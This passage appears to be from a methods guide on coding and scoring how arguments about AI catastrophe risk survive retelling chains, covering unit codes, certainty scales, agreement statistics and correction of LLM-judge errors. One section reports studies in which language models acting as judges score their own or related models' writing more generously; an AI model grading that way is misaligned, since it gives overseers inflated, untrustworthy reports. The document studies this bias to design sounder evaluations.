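Three-quarters of the podcast conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise. Koçak and colleagues found that guests left unstated 5 percent of their forecasts and 9 percent of their factual premises, but about 32 percent of causal premises, 40 percent of definitional ones and 43 percent of evaluative ones. These figures depend on the method, since the models filled in whatever premises a coherent speaker would need.

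A stricter method uses formal logic. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system in which a language model first looks for fallacies and then writes the argument out as premises and a conclusion, adding whatever is missing. A model translates these sentences into logical formulas and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The argument is valid if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The solver then removes any premise that no valid proof uses. Before the system included this step, 32 percent of reconstructions contained such a premise.

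A logically tidy reconstruction can still misrepresent the speaker. A model therefore translates the formulas back into English, and another step checks whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the result fails, the system tries again. A human expert agreed with 99 percent of a sample of the translations into logic and 89 percent of a sample of the judgments about faithfulness. On average, about 41 percent of the premises in the finished reconstructions were unstated in the original text.

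Pastor and Oostdijk point out that anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". Ryu and colleagues add a premise of this form to arguments that were never meant as strict proofs. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the system to find false premises in peer reviews, and gave trivially true premises a weight of zero. A retelling study should do the same, because a connecting premise that adds no content gives retellers nothing to keep or lose.

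The solver has two other drawbacks for this purpose. First, it could remove a premise that the study needs. In the risk text, the conclusion follows from P2 (people will fail to give AI systems suitable goals), P4 (the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals) and an unstated premise that powerful systems with unsuitable goals would take control from humanity. A simple proof does not need P1, that people will build such systems, so pruning could remove it, even though P1 is in the text and the study measures whether retellers repeat it. Second, ordinary formal logic has no symbol for "probably", so a unit list built from it would lack qualifiers that the researcher wants to track. When Ryu and colleagues tested the earlier system on inductive arguments, which offer support short of proof, it recast 81 percent of them as deductive ones. The solver is best used only to find premises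 that the source text leaves unstated, while the unit list stays close to the text's own words.

Retellings leave premises unstated too, and a generous coder who knows the source text can find all of its premises in almost any retelling. Pastor and Oostdijk faced a similar problem with tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. They required at least two parts of an argument to be explicit, allowed coders to reconstruct only one missing part apart from necessary common sense, and insisted that the result follow a recognizable pattern of reasoning. Adapted to retellings, the rule is that a coder may credit an unstated source premise only if:

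- the retelling states a conclusion and at least one other premise for it;
- the step between them fails without the missing premise, and a reader who had never seen the source text would supply it;
- the coder credits no other unstated premise in the same retelling.

The retelling "AI systems won't have goals that suit humanity, so humanity will likely lose control" leaves out a premise. Bad goals alone would not make humanity lose control, and most readers will assume that the systems are powerful enough to get their way, so the coder can credit P4. P3 gets no credit, because AI systems could become powerful for many reasons besides competition. The coder should write down the missing premise before looking at the unit list, to avoid reading the source text into the retelling. The coder should also mark units credited this way as "implied", so that analysts can check whether the results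 change without them.

A rhetorical question should count as stating what it conveys, which is how Pastor and Oostdijk treat it. Someone who retells the skeptical text as "Wouldn't people notice and switch it off?" has stated P3 and P4.

### The codes

Each source unit gets exactly one of the first five codes below. The sixth is for claims that match no source unit.

| Code | Use it when | Example from the risk text |
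|---|---|---|
| Kept | The retelling makes the same claim in any words | "likely" becomes "probably" |
| Weakened | The claim survives but commits the reteller to less | "AI systems will gain the power" becomes "some AI systems will gain the power" |
| Strengthened | The claim survives but commits the reteller to more | "AI systems will gain the power" becomes "every AI system will gain the power" |
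| Reversed | The retelling asserts the opposite | "lose control" becomes "keep control" |
| Dropped | The unit is missing and the coder cannot credit it | "Some experts argue" disappears |
| Added | The retelling makes a claim that the source text neither states nor implies | "within ten years" appears |

A coder can tell whether a unit was weakened or strengthened by checking which version implies the other. "Every AI system will gain power" implies "some AI systems will gain power", but not the reverse, so the "every" version is stronger. If neither version implies the other, the reteller has replaced the unit. For example, if "the most capable systems" in P3 becomes "the cheapest systems", the coder records P3 as dropped and the new claim as an addition.

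Qualifiers need an ordered scale. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, used a seven-level one for claims about cause and effect. After "no statement" and "no relation", it rises from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to plain "increases". *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) uses a four-level version, which is quicker to apply but misses small changes. A scale for forecasts about AI could have five levels:

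1. could, might, possibly
2. may well, a good chance
3. probably, likely
4. almost certainly
5. certainly, inevitably

The coder records a qualifier as kept if it stays within the same level, strengthened if it moves to a higher level and weakened if it moves to a lower one. If the retelling uses "will" with no word for the degree of certainty, the coder records the qualifier as dropped.

The coder counts a dropped qualifier as one change. If a retelling turns "They will probably fail" into "They will fail", the coder records Q1 as dropped and P2 as kept. The coder marks P2 as "strengthened" only if the claim itself becomes stronger, for instance if the retelling says that people will fail to give AI systems any goals at all.

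Ready-made checklists can cause the same double counting. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions for checking whether a summary preserves certainty. Three cover whether the summary omits hedging words, presents a tentative claim as definitive, or turns a hypothesis into an established fact. These are useful reminders of what to look for, but a single missing "may" could produce a "yes" to all three. Another question, about whether a summary shifts a claim from particular people to a broader consensus, applies directly to the attribution unit, where "Some experts argue" is strengthened if it becomes "Experts agree".

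Inferential links get their own codes because a retelling can keep every premise but drop the reasoning that connects them. A reteller might write that competition will favor the most capable systems, that AI systems will gain power, and that humanity will likely lose control, without indicating that any of these claims is a reason for another. Coders should record a link as kept only if the retelling expresses it with wording such as "so", "because" or "which means". This strict rule will miss some reasoning that readers infer for themselves, but it prevents coders from filling in reasoning that the retelling leaves out.

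A qualifier limits a claim, and a link connects two claims. If a retelling drops or reverses a premise, the coder also records any qualifier or link that depended on it as dropped, and notes that it was lost with its claim. Otherwise, a retelling that cut a whole premise would look as if its author had also separately chosen to sound more confident.

The coder counts each new claim that could be true or false by itself as one addition, even if the retelling repeats it. A premise that the source argument needs but leaves unstated is not an addition, so "and nobody will be able to stop these systems" is acceptable in a retelling of the risk text. "That would be a tragedy" is an addition, because the source text predicts a loss of control without evaluating it.

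Coders should do this work over several readings. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes pilot studies in which coders agreed very little when they judged causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism together. The researchers then made each judgment a separate task. A coder scoring a retelling can go through the premises and conclusion first, then make separate passes for qualifiers, links and additions.

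### Formulas

Suppose the source text has $n$ units, and let $n_k$, $n_w$ and $n_s$ be the numbers that a retelling keeps, weakens and strengthens. Retention is

$$R = \frac{n_k + n_w + n_s}{n}.$$

Weakened and strengthened units count as retained because the claim is still there. Reversed and dropped units do not count, but a study should report reversals separately from dropped units, since a retelling that reaches the opposite conclusion misleads people in a way that a shorter one doesn't.

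Link retention uses the same formula for links alone:

$$L = \frac{\text{links retained}}{\text{links in the source text}}.$$

A useful second version counts only links between claims that both survive, which shows how often retellers keep the claims but lose the reasoning.

Net strengthening is the balance of upward and downward changes among the retained units:

$$N = \frac{n_s - n_w}{n_k + n_w + n_s}.$$

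The score runs from −1, if every retained unit is weaker, to 1, if every one is stronger. It doesn't count dropped qualifiers, so it can be zero for a retelling that has lost every "probably". Any table of results should therefore also show the share of qualifiers missing from retained claims.

If $a_i$ is the number of additions in retelling $i$, the average over $M$ retellings is

$$\bar{a} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_M}{M}.$$

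Additions are not a share of anything, because there is no limit to what a reteller can add.

The retention formula gives every unit the same weight, whereas *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) gives the same weight to each main part of an argument, such as the issue, the reasons and the conclusion. *ARC* measures how well summaries of legal opinions and scientific articles cover these parts. A language model splits each part into simple facts and labels each fact as supported, missing or contradicted by the summary. The score for a part is the share of its facts that the summary supports, and the overall score is the average across parts, so a part with one fact counts as much as a part with six. On 87 legal summaries, this score correlated somewhat better with experts' ratings of coverage than the best measure of word overlap did (0.59 against 0.54). Weighting every unit equally is simpler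 and makes the meaning of a score of 0.6 obvious, but both methods involve a judgment about how much each part of an argument matters.

### Two scored retellings

Here is an invented retelling of the risk text:

> People are going to build AI that pursues goals by itself, and they will fail to give it goals that suit humanity. It will get the power to achieve its goals, so humanity will almost certainly lose control of the future. That could happen within ten years.

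And one of the skeptical text:

> Dangerous AI systems will probably need people for electricity and chips. People will notice when one becomes a threat. They will also switch it off in time, and governments will pass new laws. Humanity might keep control of the future.

| Unit | Risk retelling | Skeptical retelling |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Dropped | Dropped |
| P1 | Kept | Dropped |
| P2 | Kept | Kept |
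| Q1 | Dropped: "will fail" | Kept |
| P3 | Dropped | Kept |
| L1 | Dropped with P3 | Dropped: "also" replaces "so" |
| P4 | Kept | Kept |
| L2 | Kept: "so" | Dropped |
| Q2 | Strengthened: "almost certainly" | Weakened: "might" |
| C | Kept | Kept |
| Added | "within ten years" | "governments will pass new laws" |

P3 gets no credit as an unstated premise in the risk retelling, because the retelling states P4 outright and the conclusion doesn't need a reason for P4. P1 gets no credit as an unstated premise in the skeptical retelling either, because people could notice a dangerous system and switch it off without having decided whether to build it.

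| Measure | Risk retelling | Skeptical retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Link retention | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Link retention where both ends survive | 1/1 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Qualifiers missing from surviving claims | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Net strengthening | 1/6 = 0.17 | −1/6 = −0.17 |
| Additions | 1 | 1 |

### Why one score is not enough

The two retellings have the same retention and the same number of additions, so a fidelity score that combined only these would rate them equal. A two-stage average in the style of Elaraby and Litman also gives both retellings 0.55. It averages first within each of five groups (premises, conclusion, links, qualifiers and attribution) and then across the groups. Yet the risk retelling is still an argument, though stated more confidently than the original, while the skeptical retelling has become a list of remarks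 with a tentative conclusion.

Both retellings make catastrophe sound more likely, because one strengthens a risk argument and the other weakens a skeptical one. Yet their average net strengthening is zero, which would suggest that certainty had not changed. Researchers should therefore reverse the sign for skeptical texts before averaging if they want to know whether retelling makes people more worried, but not if they want to know whether it makes arguments more confident in general. It is best to report the numbers of strengthened and weakened units for each side, so that readers can do either calculation.

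Increases and decreases also cancel out in real data. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that most of the language models tested raised the certainty of scientific claims more often than they lowered it. When the models were told to preserve certainty, increases and decreases roughly balanced. A net score would have been close to zero, but about 40 percent of the rewritten claims still differed in certainty from the originals. Wührl and colleagues found changes in both directions when journalists and Twitter users reported scientific findings. Of the findings that papers presented as certain, 15 percent were reported as uncertain, and 13 percent of the uncertain ones were reported as certain. Generality changed mostly in one direction, with 49 percent of the reports more general than the paper. Averaging certainty and generality into one index would have hidden both patterns.

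### Comparing with the source and the previous version

In a chain, later retellers never see the source text. If the first reteller drops P3, the second has no P3 to repeat, so comparing each version only with the source text would count the loss against both. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual change, because each step might look almost faithful even when the final argument differs greatly from the source.

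Sumner and colleagues show how much the intermediate version can matter. They compared British news stories about health research with both the scientific papers and the universities' press releases. Where the research had found only a correlation, 39 percent of news stories made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release had already exaggerated the claim, 81 percent of the stories did so too, against 18 percent when it had not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the journalists copied the exaggeration, but it shows that much of it was there before they wrote. Someone comparing only the papers and the news would probably have blamed the journalists.

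Comparing retellings only with the source can also miss changes that are later reversed. If one reteller changes "likely" to "almost certainly" and the next changes it back, the qualifier counts as kept. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had models paraphrase scientific findings five times in a row and compared every version with the original. The shares of versions that were more certain and less certain than the original both jumped at the first paraphrase and then stayed roughly level. The later paraphrases may have left certainty alone, or they may have kept changing it, with some versions returning to the original level while others moved away from it.

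Both comparisons fit into one set of numbers. Let $R_t$ be the share of source units present at step $t$, and let $r_t$ be the share of the source units present at step $t-1$ that are still present at step $t$. If no lost unit ever comes back,

$$R_t = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_t.$$

Suppose the first reteller retains eight of the ten units and the second retains six of those eight. Then $r_1$ is 0.8, $r_2$ is 0.75 and $R_2$ is 0.6. If $R_2$ is instead 0.7, the second reteller has restored a unit that the first one dropped.

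Coders also need to track additions. If the first reteller says that humanity could lose control "within ten years" and the next four repeat it, all five versions contain a claim that the source text lacks, but only the first reteller added it. Coders can label each addition when it first appears and then score it at later steps like any other unit. Researchers can then tell how often retellers add claims and how long those claims survive.

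## Checking human coders and automatic scoring

The formulas for retention and net strengthening are reliable only if the codes are right. But deciding whether "AI could end up in charge" keeps the risk text's conclusion takes judgment, and two careful people may disagree. A large chain experiment can produce more retellings than people have time to read, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of a human coder. Both people and language models make mistakes, which are most harmful when they are more common for one side of the AI debate.

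### Training coders and hiding information from them

Coders first train on retellings that will not count towards the results. They score these separately and compare answers, and the researcher rewrites any rule that two coders read differently. Clearer rules can greatly improve agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without training or discussion. On a task about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement rose to 0.64. They coded the same texts both times, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A researcher should therefore test revised rules on new retellings.

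Two coders should then independently score every retelling, or at least a random sample from each side and step. They shouldn't know which step a retelling comes from, which condition it belongs to, or whether a person or a language model wrote it. A coder who expects arguments to decay may find more losses in a text labeled "step 5". Giving the retellings random numbers and mixing their order prevents most of this bias, although coders may still guess that a very short text comes from a late step.

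With published texts, the researcher should hide the author and outlet too. The two coders in *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) rated the ideology of 120 articles from the text alone, without seeing the outlet's name or web address. Labels can change how people read the same words. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer randomly attached party names to statements from Austrian party manifestos, then had ten coders judge whether the statements were positive or negative about immigration. The Green Party's name raised the chance of a "positive" code by 22 percentage points. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four language models, the same name raised it by 46 points. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason to hide names from LLM judges as well.

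Researchers cannot hide an argument's side from coders, because the text reveals it. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) summarizes research that found coders' ideology and knowledge affect how they judge political stances. A study of AI arguments therefore needs coders who disagree about AI, since like-minded coders could agree almost perfectly while sharing the same bias. The researcher can ask applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then assign every retelling to one worried coder and one skeptical coder. If the worried coders find more surviving units than their partners in the risk texts, but not in the company control texts, the coders' views are probably affecting their codes.

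A third coder can settle disputes. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), two experts in European politics classified each pair of statements and a third decided where they differed. The third coder shouldn't know who gave which code. The researcher should keep the original codes, because agreement statistics measure agreement before disputes are settled. If a dispute exposes a gap in the manual and the researcher adds a rule, the coders have to recheck every earlier retelling the rule affects.

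### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 units is kept, counting weakened and strengthened units as kept.

| | Coder B: kept | Coder B: not kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: kept** | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| **Coder A: not kept** | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

They agree on 160 units, or 0.80. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both coders mark 70 percent of units as kept. If they handed out their codes at random in those proportions, they would agree on $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ of the units. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

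$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

The coders have achieved about half of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the codes together. Here $D_o$ is 0.20, $D_e$ is about 0.42 and alpha is also about 0.52. Alpha is more flexible than kappa, since it allows for more than two coders and for missing codes. It can also take account of order. On the five-level certainty scale, confusing "probably" with "almost certainly" then counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing "might" with "certainly".

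Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, regards 0.80 as satisfactory and anything below 0.67 as poor. The coders in the example fall well short. Nakamura and colleagues reached 0.67 on only three of their 14 tasks, though trained coders would probably have done better.

Both statistics can be low when one code is rare, even if the coders usually agree. Suppose the coders look for reversed claims in 200 units, agree that four are reversed and 186 are not, and disagree on ten. Their agreement is 0.95 but kappa is only 0.42, because two people who almost always answer "not reversed" would agree most of the time by chance. In four of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive. Raw agreement there was above 85 percent, while alpha was below 0.45. A study should therefore publish the table of counts beside the statistic, separately for premises,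 qualifiers and links. There is no fixed list of additions to agree on, so coders can instead mark each sentence of a retelling as containing an addition or not.

Disputed units also make retention uncertain. If all 40 disputed units in the example could reasonably be coded either way, retention is between 120/200 and 160/200, or 0.60 and 0.80. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting such bounds for texts that remain ambiguous after the researcher has made the codebook as clear as possible. This range is wide enough to hide a 20-point difference between risk and skeptical arguments.

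### Four kinds of automatic measure

Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE count the words or sequences of words that two texts share, so they are a poor test of whether a retelling preserves an argument. Changing "humanity will likely lose control of the future" to "humanity will likely keep control of the future" reverses the conclusion but leaves seven of the eight words the same. The paraphrase "People probably won't stay in charge" shares no words with the original, even though its conclusion is the same.

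Embedding measures such as BERTScore turn words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that have related meanings or uses. This lets them match "likely" with "probably". But "lose" and "keep" also appear in similar contexts, so a retelling that swaps one for the other may get a high score even though it reverses the claim.

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, which is close to how a coder decides whether a claim has become stronger or weaker. The researcher can run it in both directions on each unit. It is weakest at detecting additions. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which scored summaries of clinical trials, entailment scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human faithfulness ratings, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims.

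An LLM judge can apply the coding manual directly. Twelve of the 13 language models that Nakamura and colleagues tested agreed with the human coders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, average human agreement was 0.61 and these models scored between 0.47 and 0.64. But each task was a single yes-or-no question about a text, and scoring ten linked units is harder.

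Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared all four kinds of measure on arguments. Four specialists read 126 computer-generated summaries and counted how many of a debate's main points each one covered. The researchers then calculated how closely each automatic measure tracked the average human score. They also tried match scorers, which are smaller models trained to recognize when an argument makes a given point. The best correlations were:

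| Measure | All debates together | Within each topic and side |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, embedding or entailment | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Match scorer | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLM judge | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The LLM judge did best by a clear margin. Its figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of nine settings tried on the same summaries, but even the worst setting reached a correlation of 0.73 across debates. A more serious limitation is that correlation does not detect a constant error. A judge that counted one point too many in every summary would still correlate perfectly with the human counts. Coverage of main points also leaves out qualifiers and links.

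Entailment models may do better on simpler material. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) found that they scored answers to questions about as well as LLM judges did and were cheaper to run.

Cunningham and colleagues found that standard measures can miss large changes in the structure of an argument. They had two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, summarize two European Parliament debates. They then compared how much support each proposal had in the debates and in the summaries, calculated on a scale from 0 to 1 from a map of which statements supported or attacked it.

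| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-2) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Proposals whose support stayed within 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Embedding similarity was almost the same for every summary, and Haiku scored better on entailment in the first debate. But in the second debate, Haiku's summary did not preserve the level of support for any proposal. The proposal on better regulation, for example, scored 0.47 in the debate, meaning opinion was nearly balanced. It scored 0.54 in Sonnet's summary, which kept six opposing statements, and 0.89 in Haiku's, which kept one. Word overlap differed between the summaries, but a low score could mean that a model either dropped arguments or reworded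 them.

This small demonstration used two debates and two summarizing models. Haiku also drew the maps, and it classified only 68 percent of test pairs correctly. Nobody checked whether readers would find the same summaries unfaithful. The results are still a good reason to score units rather than rely on general similarity. Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar gap between text similarity and how many units survived in their chains.

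### What scoring errors do to the results

An LLM judge can miss a unit that is there or credit one that is not. Its sensitivity, $s_1$, is the share of truly kept units that it marks as kept. Its specificity, $s_0$, is the share of units not kept that it marks as not kept. If true retention is $R$, the judge will on average report

$$P = s_1 R + (1 - s_0)(1 - R).$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, this becomes $P = 0.2 + 0.7R$. True retention of 0.70 appears as 0.69 and true retention of 0.50 as 0.55, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 14. For the same reason, loss over a chain looks slower than it is. A retelling that kept nothing would still score 0.20 on average, and a researcher might mistake these false positives for a core of the argument that survives every retelling.

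Equal error rates on both sides shrink the measured difference between them, but unequal rates can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.8 for both sides, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for risk texts and 0.8 for skeptical ones. If true retention is 0.50 for both, measured retention will be 0.55 for the risk texts and 0.50 for the skeptical ones. Sensitivity might differ in this way if the judge's training data included more paraphrases of the risk argument, making them easier for it to recognize.

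Language models may also be biased about AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models predicted a salary about 10 percent higher for the same job when its title was changed to an AI-related one. It's unclear whether this bias would affect how models score arguments, or in which direction, so researchers have to measure scoring errors separately for arguments on each side.

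### Correcting the errors

Solving the equation for $R$ gives a correction:

$$R = \frac{P + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}.$$

In the example, the risk score becomes $(0.55 - 0.20)/0.70 = 0.50$ and the skeptical score becomes $(0.50 - 0.20)/0.60 = 0.50$, which removes the false gap. The formula comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $s_1$ and $s_0$. Researchers estimate these two values from a calibration sample scored by both people and the judge.

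The correction needs separate error rates for each side. Applying the risk texts' rates to both would make the skeptical score $(0.50 - 0.20)/0.70 = 0.43$ and widen the false gap from five points to seven. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a worse case from real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and one was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw scores put the better model 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind.

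A small denominator, $s_1 + s_0 - 1$, also magnifies every error in the estimates. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Fiedler used separate error rates for the two models, the corrected difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from about −64 to +53 points.

Even a fairly good judge may save little human work with this formula. Suppose people code 200 units for one side, half kept and half not, and the judge scores an unlimited number of others. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the 95 percent interval around a corrected retention of 0.50 is about 7 points either way. Estimating retention directly from 200 randomly chosen units coded by people would give the same precision. Both calculations treat units as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow when several units come from one retelling. Lee and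 colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat direct human scoring on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of the human codes. It starts with retention in the human-coded sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's scores for all the retellings and for the sample. In the same example, the interval narrows to about 5 points either way. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested. In biology, its estimate had the right direction but was too large, at about 14 points for a 4.8-point lead. The human-coded sample must be drawn at random from the retellings it represents.

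All these corrections treat the settled human codes as correct. If coders agree only as well as the pair in the worked example, much of the judge's apparent error may come from the coders' mistakes.

### Validating the judge for each side and step

The researcher can adjust the judge's instructions on practice retellings, but should then leave the instructions and the model version unchanged while testing them on new retellings. The test sample has to include every side of the argument and every step in the chain, with separate groups for human and model retellings if the study has both. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate judges for different groups of texts, but warns that the method may not work for groups missing from the calibration data. A judge tested only on first retellings might do badly on the short, vague versions at the end of a chain.

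With two sides and five steps, there are ten groups to sample. People code the units without seeing the judge's answers, and the researcher reports the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group with confidence intervals. Late steps need larger samples because fewer units are kept. If true retention has fallen to 0.20, a random hundred units contain only about 20 kept ones, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity. Coders can continue through randomly chosen units until they have found enough kept ones. Adding units because the judge marked them as kept would inflate the estimate of its sensitivity.

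People looking for gaps in the manual can also concentrate on units where several judges disagree. The models tested by Nakamura and colleagues were about three times as divided on texts that divided the human coders as on other texts. Units chosen for disagreement must not be added to the random validation sample, because they are harder than average.

### Why the judge should come from another family

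Language models often score their own writing too generously, and sometimes that of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, similar to marking each unit as kept or not. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. In the running example, a 50 percent increase would raise false credits from 20 to 30 percent, and true retention of 0.50 would appear as 0.60 instead of 0.55.

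The preference can extend to a whole model family, meaning similar models from one developer. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families compared pairs of answers, and none judged its own. Each family's judge still gave answers from other models in its family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

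*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the writer's name removed only about 8 percent of the judges' preference for their own work. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, panels of judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any model that wrote the retellings. If the retellers come from many families, the researcher can use several judges and leave out each judge's scores for retellings by models in its own family.

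This matters most when a study compares retelling models with one another. If one model retells both the risk and the skeptical texts, a related judge may favor both about equally. Comparing human chains with model chains is harder, because even a judge from another model family may prefer machine-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95 percent of trials, while human judges did so in 36 percent. The models' extra preference for their own text was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If the shared preference carries over to scoring units, any LLM judge could make the model chains look more faithful than the human ones. Detecting this would require separate human-coded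 samples from both kinds of chain.

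## Running retelling chains with people

The design of a chain affects what its retellings contain. Someone who has to repeat an argument aloud from memory may drop different parts from someone who has ten minutes to write it down, and these differences can build up along the chain. Several design choices for longer chains depend on evidence about how people lose qualifiers, and the most detailed evidence comes from experiments with a single retelling.

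### What one retelling loses

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In the main experiment, 540 people in the United States listened to two short forecasts, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about an unnamed retailer's revenue. They then recorded their own spoken versions. The researchers randomly varied each forecast's level (whether the speaker predicted a rise or a fall) and its reliability. In some recordings they varied reliability only through words such as "definitely" or "possibly", while in others they also varied the speaker's credentials, sources and fluency.

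Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling, then estimated what the first speaker had predicted and how reliable the prediction was. Among those who heard originals, switching from a predicted fall to a predicted rise shifted the estimated level by 1.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how much answers vary). Among those who heard retellings, the shift was 0.88. The loss of sensitivity is

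$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{shift among people who heard retellings}}{\text{shift among people who heard originals}}.$$

For reliability, the shift fell from 1.18 to 0.12. The paper's headline figures are losses of 34 percent for level and 91 percent for reliability, and its regressions give 35.5 and 90.1 percent. Adding numbers such as "90% confident" to the forecasts didn't help. About half of the retellings then mentioned reliability, but listeners still lost 89 percent of their sensitivity to it.

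Reliable forecasts came to sound less reliable as they were retold, and unreliable ones came to sound more reliable. On average, retelling did not make the forecasts sound more reliable. The cautious and confident versions of the matched texts can show whether the same happens to AI risk arguments.

Graeber and colleagues also tested why people lost information about reliability. When they told some participants that a bonus depended equally on conveying level and reliability, the losses were still 40 percent for level and 65 percent for reliability. When they let 97 people choose whether level or reliability would determine their bonus, 62 percent chose reliability, so most did not expect it to be harder to convey. Participants also remembered the original's reliability when asked afterwards. The researchers concluded that it had not come to mind while people were speaking.

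In a final experiment, 244 retellers saw a reminder about both level and reliability in large red letters on the recording page. The loss of reliability fell to 39 percent and the loss of level rose to 53 percent, so the loss of reliability was no longer the greater of the two.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that people lost information about reliability "more than twice as much" as the claim itself. The 2025 version reported about three times as much. Both versions reach the same conclusion about what comes to mind.

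The main instructions in a chain study should not mention certainty, because everyday requests rarely do. In a collection of recorded British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found 19,863 questions about second-hand information, and only two asked how certain or reliable the answer was.

### Who takes part

Most online chains recruit members of the public through paid research platforms such as Prolific. This suits a first study of AI arguments, but journalists and AI researchers also retell these arguments and may change them in different ways. Derex and colleagues describe chains in which people copied clay figurines. Experts' copies were off by about 8 percent, compared with about 15 percent for other people's. If the same holds for arguments, AI researchers should preserve more premises than the public does.

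However, expertise could also lead people to add opinions. Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News* describes ten experiments in which Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim had 11,000 participants successively summarize news stories. Retellers replaced facts with opinions, especially when they thought they knew more about the subject than their audience did. A researcher retelling the risk text might therefore repeat all four premises but add an opinion on them.

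Experts are scarce, and a chain of five AI researchers produces only one retelling of the source text itself. It is more efficient to have each expert retell the source text once and compare the results with the first step of the public chains. A chain from a researcher to a journalist to a member of the public looks more realistic, but some chains would need a different order to separate the effect of being a journalist from the effect of being second.

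### Reading time and delay

In the experiment by Moussaid and colleagues, the first person in each chain had three minutes to read each of six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent. Popovic and colleagues used the same articles and reading times, then gave each participant 17 minutes to write a message. Acerbi gave people a story of five or six sentences to read at their own pace, then had them rewrite it on a new screen, where they could no longer see the original.

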